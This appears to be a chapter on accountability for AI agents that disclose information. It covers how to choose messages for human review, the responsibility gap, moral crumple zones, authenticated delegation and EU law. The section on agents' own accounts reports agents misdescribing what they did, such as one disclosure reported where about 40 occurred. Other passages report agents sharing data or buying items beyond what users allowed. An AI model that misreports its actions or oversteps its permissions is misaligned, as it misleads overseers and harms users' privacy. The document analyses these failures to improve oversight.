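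errors left = all errors − (errors among the reviewed messages × share caught)

| What she reviews | Time | Errors she sees | Errors she catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 messages | 33 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 chosen at random | About 3 minutes | 0.4 | 0.24 | 3.76 |
| 20 that contain 3 of the errors | About 3 minutes | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Reviewing 20 random messages takes a tenth as long as reviewing all of them and catches a tenth as many errors, so it is no more efficient. Spending the same three minutes on messages picked out as risky catches more than seven times as many errors. The value of review therefore depends heavily on how well a person or machine chooses what the reviewer sees.

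In this example, full review leaves the fewest errors only if the reviewer stays equally alert. If she catches less than 45% of errors when reading all 200, she will let through more than if she carefully read only the 20 risky ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 28% of people oversaw the draft well. If she caught errors at that rate, full review would leave about 2.9. The 28% is not a true catch rate, since each person saw one draft and had no warning, but it suggests that 60% may be too high.

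These calculations count all errors equally. In a clinic, sending a diagnosis to an employer is far worse than sending an appointment time to the wrong colleague. A good system would choose messages for review based on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. It would show the reviewer a message about a diagnosis even if the agent was almost certainly right.

### Systems that predict the user's decision

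Wu and colleagues propose software that learns which data a person would share and then decides on that person's behalf. It combines a language model, which is given the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, which uses the decisions of similar people. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of their participants.

The program predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but always allowing sharing would have been right 69% of the time, because people had allowed it in 5,244 of the cases. For a new user with no recorded decisions, the program scored 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. Answers to between one and four earlier requests raised the score to 77.7%. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge such a program, because one that always allowed sharing would share everything the user wanted to keep private.

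The program wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, about 350 disclosures in the test, and wrongly blocked 14.8% of those they had allowed. If it made the same errors with the clinics' agent and nobody checked its decisions, it would let through an average of 0.6 of the four wrong disclosures each day. It would also block 29 good ones a day, so the staff would probably switch it off within a week.

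The program looks much better as a way to choose messages for review. Suppose the agent sends the messages the program allows and shows the reviewer those the program would block. She would get about 32 messages a day, including 3.4 of the four errors. Reading them would take between five and six minutes and leave about two errors, while reviewing every message would take 33 minutes and leave 1.6.

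This calculation assumes that the program would recognise the agent's mistakes as well as it predicted people's answers, which nobody has tested. The program judged whether a tool could have a type of data, such as a travel itinerary, and did not read messages for what they might reveal. The test also left out every decision in which people had asked the agent to check again next time. Those decisions made up more than half of the total on average, and probably included many of the hardest.

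Wu and colleagues also tried letting the program decide only when it was very confident. Its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. With 200 messages, the reviewer would still have to make about 148 decisions, which would take almost 25 minutes.

The program's accuracy also varied between users. It averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users whose choices the program predicted worst, and was 49.0% for one person. That person shared freely in some parts of life and refused in others, so the program guessed wrong when it applied choices from one part to another. People who draw careful distinctions may therefore get the least help. The researchers suggest setting different confidence levels for different users and subjects, and leaving out types of data on which people disagree strongly, such as account passwords.

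The program learns what people allow, which is often more than the task requires. It could therefore automate their bad habits, as Maes feared. The patients whose details Bridget's agent sends would not have made any of the decisions the agent learned from.

For this reason, a prediction should not override a firm rule. Bridget could have the mail server block addresses she has not listed, have the agent ask her before it sends health information to anyone new, and let the program choose which other messages to show her. She would also need to check some of the rest. In the clinic example, when the reviewer reads 20 well-chosen messages a day, one error a day remains among the 180 that nobody reads. If she also checked 20 of those at random each day, even after the agent had sent them, she would read a message containing an error about once every nine days and notice an error about once every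 15 days. She could not take back a message already sent, but she could correct the rule that let it through.

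## Accountability when no person made the choice

Bridget's agent will eventually send a message it should not have, however well she chooses which ones to check, and no person will have decided to send it. The patient whose employer learned of her divorce will still want to know who caused the disclosure, who will explain it and who will put it right, and these may be different people.

### Cause, explanation and repair

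The table applies these questions to two of Bridget's cases, one a disclosure and the other an omission.

| | Email copied to a patient's employer | AI answer that left out the age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | The company that built the agent, and Bridget, who let it send without review | The company that runs the assistant |
| Who must explain it | Bridget to the patient, and the company to Bridget | The company to Bridget, and Bridget to any patient she advised |
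| Who must repair it | Bridget, by contacting the employer, and the company, by correcting the fault | The company, by correcting the answer, and Bridget, by warning those patients |

Someone can owe an explanation or a remedy without being at fault. If the company had promised that the agent would never copy in third parties, Bridget would have had good reason to trust it. She would still have to answer to the patient, because the patient gave her information to the practice, not to a software company, and Bridget is the person who can ring the employer.

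The person who has to fix a problem is often not the one who could have prevented it. Mint describes a San Francisco woman whose shopping agent, made by the startup Instinct, bought a bikini she says she never approved. By her account, the agent sends an approval link for credit card purchases, but this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the company caused the problem by linking approval to the method of payment. She could not cancel the order and could only hope to return it.

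### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody can justly answer for certain actions of machines. The best-known version comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer's instructions tell the user what the machine will do, so the user answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer answers for defects.
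3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually reduce average waiting times, but software that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen this one.

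The third step needs adjusting for today's agents, because the language model in an agent like Bridget's does not usually retrain itself as it works. It is hard to predict mainly because its input can be almost any combination of emails, notes and stored memories. The result is similar, since neither Bridget nor the company could have known that this agent would copy in this employer.

The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker, because a company that cannot predict a particular error may still predict how many errors there will be. Suppose a million people use an agent that sends ten messages a day for each of them, and one message in a thousand goes to the wrong person. The company should expect 10,000 wrong disclosures a day. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between about 9,800 and 10,200 on 95% of days. The company can reduce that number by testing more or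 giving the agent narrower permissions, or it can decide not to release the agent.

Matthias anticipates this reply and objects that a statistic is no guarantee against a single error. That is true, but in other parts of life people answer for risks they knowingly create. A haulage firm can't predict which of its lorries will crash this year, but it still has to maintain their brakes. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it did not properly warn buyers of the dangers. This concession leaves designers and operators answerable for much of what their systems do.

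When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline used a version of the gap argument, claiming that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The trade publication CX Foundation (2026) reports that the argument failed in 2024 and the airline was held responsible for what the chatbot had written. Nobody at Air Canada had chosen those words, but the company had put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers.

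The argument still describes a real gap in blame. If a company tests its agent carefully and warns users about its limits, and a user sets sensible permissions, a leak may be nobody's fault. Society can spread the cost of such accidents through insurance or taxes, as Matthias notes, and the law can require someone to explain and repair the harm even if no one was at fault. Compensation may still feel inadequate to a patient whose colleagues now know about her divorce, because nobody has done anything they ought to regret.

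### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people often find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

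One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The staff had made mistakes, but the information in the control room was misleading, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

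Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that her phone had distracted her during the trip, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, in which one person watched a mostly reliable machine for hours.

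An approval button can create a moral crumple zone in the same way. Suppose Bridget's agent makes her confirm 200 drafts a day. When one leaks something, the company can point out that she approved it, but it could have predicted from the experiment with leaking drafts that she would miss many leaks. Matt Robb clicked "always allow" before Muse sold his keyboard, but Meta decided how much that click would allow.

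A fairer approach is to blame each party according to what it could have noticed and changed. If the agent had clearly warned Bridget that the patient's employer was about to receive the message and she had ignored the warning, most of the blame would be hers. If the employer's address had been one of nine in a collapsed CC line, the company would deserve much more of the blame.

### What meaningful human control requires

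Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify the kind of control that would prevent a responsibility gap. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) took its title phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they meant their account to apply more widely. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
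- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to make every choice. A mail server that delivers only to Bridget's list of approved addresses responds to her reasons for having the list even while she sleeps. An agent that copies an employer on her reply to the insurer because his address was in the thread fails the tracking condition, since her reasons for replying had nothing to do with him.

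A person who clicks "approve" without understanding the agent does not satisfy the tracing condition, and neither does a manager whom a company names as responsible for its agents but never trains. The account therefore helps address the moral crumple zone, because a company cannot meet the condition just by putting someone close enough to take the blame.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Bridget wants the insurer to pay quickly, the patient wants to keep her divorce private, and the company may want to keep its computing costs low. An agent could follow one person's reasons and still harm another person, so somebody still has to decide whose reasons it should follow.

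### Why an agent's own account is not enough

After a failure, people expect an account of what happened. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that giving one becomes harder as systems become more complex. The easiest way to get an account is to ask the agent, but its answer may be wrong.

In October 2026 a journalist for the South Korean news site OhmyNews asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, to find research papers and download any free copies. When it finished, Claude Code reported that one of its agents had given the journalist's email address to a search service once, without anyone telling it to.

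The journalist checked the connection records and found about 40 instances. The search service required an email address, but the agent had also given the address to OpenAlex and Crossref, two databases that do not require one and only process requests a little faster for people who provide it. The journalist found no way to delete the address from the search service.

The forty instances may not have involved forty different recipients, and an email address is far less sensitive than a medical record. The journalist called the report a lie, but the agent that wrote it may have known about only one of the requests. The size of the error matters more here than the agent's motive. The agent had also volunteered the information, which prompted the journalist to look. An agent's account can therefore be a good reason to check the records, even though it is weak evidence of what they contain.

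In September 2026, Business Insider reported that another agent had misdescribed how it obtained a login code. Muse's explanation to Jason Aten was probably false as well. These few cases can't show how often agents misdescribe their own actions, but they are consistent with how language models work. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, with no guarantee that it matches what the software did.

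Records can also show whether a disclosure happened at all. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee who was using Muse to check fishing weather. Muse added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He had never given it any bank details and feared that he was seeing someone else's. Meta said that many of the messages employees had reported as possible mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or details the model had made up. He could not tell from his screen whether the balances were made up or belonged to a stranger. Someone would have to search Meta's records for a connected account with those balances.

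Ordinary logs often leave out what an investigator needs. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives an example in which Alice shares a file with Bob, then adds Carol at his request. The log shows that Alice gave Carol access but not that Bob asked for it. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice cannot tell from the log whom to hold responsible. Bucci and colleagues want logs to show who gave which permission to whom, when, and whether they later withdrew it.

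A useful record of each message Bridget's agent sends would list the recipients, the types of information shared, where the agent found that information and which permission it relied on. Ordinary software should write the record and store it where the agent cannot change it. The record should not copy the whole message unless there is a good reason, because a complete archive of patients' details could also leak.

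The person affected also needs a way to see the record. The journalist could check Claude Code's report because the connection records were available. By contrast, a reviewer in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* found that Instinct's agent used its own private browser with no live view, so she could not watch it work.

### Authenticated delegation

Records help after something has gone wrong, but authenticated delegation also lets recipients check an agent's authority before they deal with it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) define it in *Position* as instructing an agent in a way that lets others verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

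Without such a system, people often let an agent use their own login. Bucci and colleagues compare this to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut out your friend without changing your own code. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already detected personal agents at work inside customers' accounts.

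South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let an app see someone's calendar or sign her in with an existing account. If Bridget and the insurer both used the system, it would work like this:

1. Bridget signs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, which links the agent to her.
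3. She issues a delegation token, a digital permit that says, for example, that the agent may send treatment dates to this insurer until 31 December.
4. The agent presents the token when it contacts the insurer.
5. The insurer's software checks with the provider that the token is genuine and still valid, and that it covers the request.
6. If Bridget changes her mind, she cancels the token, and the next check fails. Her own login still works.

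Agents can also verify each other. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent processing a claim together. If neither can verify the other, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. Bucci and colleagues want each grant of permission in the chain to be separately cancellable and no broader than the one before it. If the last agent misuses the permission, Bridget can hold the party she dealt with responsible, and that party can hold the next one responsible. The chain has to end with people or companies, because an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be held responsible. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a car's serial number, which may help you find the driver who hit your car but doesn't pay for the damage.

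Cancelling a token or withdrawing any other access does not delete what the agent has already stored. According to AI Incident Database's *Instinct*, the product founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later, it summarised emails it had already stored. To withdraw an agent's authority fully, the user also has to delete its stored data, or the operator has to delete it automatically.

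Even a perfect token cannot show whether a permitted disclosure was appropriate. Suppose Bridget's token allowed the agent to send "treatment information" to the insurer. The summary with the patient's remark about her divorce could pass every check, because the insurer's software would verify the permission, not whether the patient expected the remark to be shared. The patient also had no part in issuing the token. Narrower permissions help, and South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life. But Shane Mac already had separate agents, and a token that allowed one of them to post on Slack would not have shown that the post contained his bank balances.

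### Which legal duties apply

European law has the most developed duties for systems that select, but they are spread across three laws, each covering only part of the field. The table assumes that Bridget's practice is in the EU.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Bridget's mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | The largest platforms and search engines | Assess risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | Usually outside these duties |
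| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Use no more data than necessary; limit fully automated decisions | Covered |
| AI Act | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them | Make human oversight possible, keep logs | Usually not high-risk |

The DSA duties behind the TikTok findings require the largest platforms and search engines to assess every year how their services could cause systemic harm, such as harm to children or elections, and to take steps to reduce the risks. An independent auditor must check each company's compliance every year, although the company pays for the audit.

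Approved researchers can also request internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. That data could show things that browser extensions cannot, such as whether a recommender has learned to change its users' tastes. But companies do not always cooperate, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

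The Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms do little for someone whose agent emails the wrong person. They cover services that spread information to the public or search the web, not agents that send private messages. They also address risks to society, so an annual audit would not explain a particular disclosure to the patient it affected.

The GDPR is more useful here. Its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and the insurer needed only dates. The practice must also report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. If the risk to the patient is high, the practice must tell her too. Bridget therefore has a legal duty to explain, even though she did not choose the recipient. The patient can claim compensation for any damage a violation causes her, including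 distress.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. For example, a bank that lets software reject a loan application must normally let the applicant ask for a human review and contest the result. Article 22 rarely helps with over-sharing, because copying a patient's employer on an email is not obviously a decision about the patient, even if it affects them seriously.

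The GDPR also exempts people who handle information for purely personal or household purposes. If Omar's agent tells a family group about a cousin's illness, the cousin probably has no claim against Omar under this law. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the agent. But the cousin would have to show what the company did wrong, and she may not know which agent Omar used.

The AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems and stop it. The rule specifically mentions automation bias. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain products, as well as systems intended for listed uses such as education or the administration of justice. An agent sold for screening job applicants would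 probably qualify, while a general assistant that answers email probably would not. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act assumes stable systems and clearly divided roles. In practice, one company may supply the language model, another may supply the agent, a third party may run a tool the agent uses, and the user may decide what to connect. Each may lack information that another has. The company that made the model may not know that Bridget works with medical notes, and she can't see how the model was tested.

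An individual's personal agent can therefore fall outside all of these laws, because it isn't a large public platform, its owner may be exempt from the GDPR, and its ordinary tasks are not high-risk. A duty of loyalty would help, but it would protect the agent's user more than the people mentioned in her messages. A simple additional rule would require operators to record the agent's disclosures and give the relevant part of the record to anyone whose information the agent sent to the wrong person.

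### The father and the medical photographs

In August 2022 The New York Times reported a case that shows how hard it can be to assign these responsibilities. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material.

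Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, family pictures and phone number. Google also reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account.

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. Google had a serious reason for choosing to scan. In 2021 the US centre that receives such reports alerted the authorities to more than 4,000 potential new victims, and some of those children might have gone on suffering if companies had waited for certainty.

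Google's process included human review, so the machine did not act alone. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. The reviewers judged the images without the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. Under contextual integrity, the flow of photographs from a parent to a doctor was appropriate, but neither the software nor the reviewers had the information needed to recognize it.

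Google had good reason not to ask Mark to explain before it reported him, since a guilty person could have used the warning to destroy evidence. This doesn't justify what happened after the police cleared him, when Google could have explained its decision and returned the account without endangering a child. It could also have let him download his unrelated email and photographs much earlier.

The law has since changed in both the United States and the EU. The US REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to report more kinds of offences against children and to preserve the material for a year instead of 90 days, but it gives people in Mark's position no right to get their accounts back. Since February 2024, the EU's DSA has required hosting services that close an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms to give the user specific reasons and disclose whether they used automated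 tools.

The DSA also gives users of online platforms a right to appeal, and it bars platforms from using software alone to decide the appeal. But this right applies to services that make content available to the public, so it may not cover private photo storage. A European father could try to rely on the GDPR's rule about automated decisions, but Google could reply that a person had looked at the photographs.
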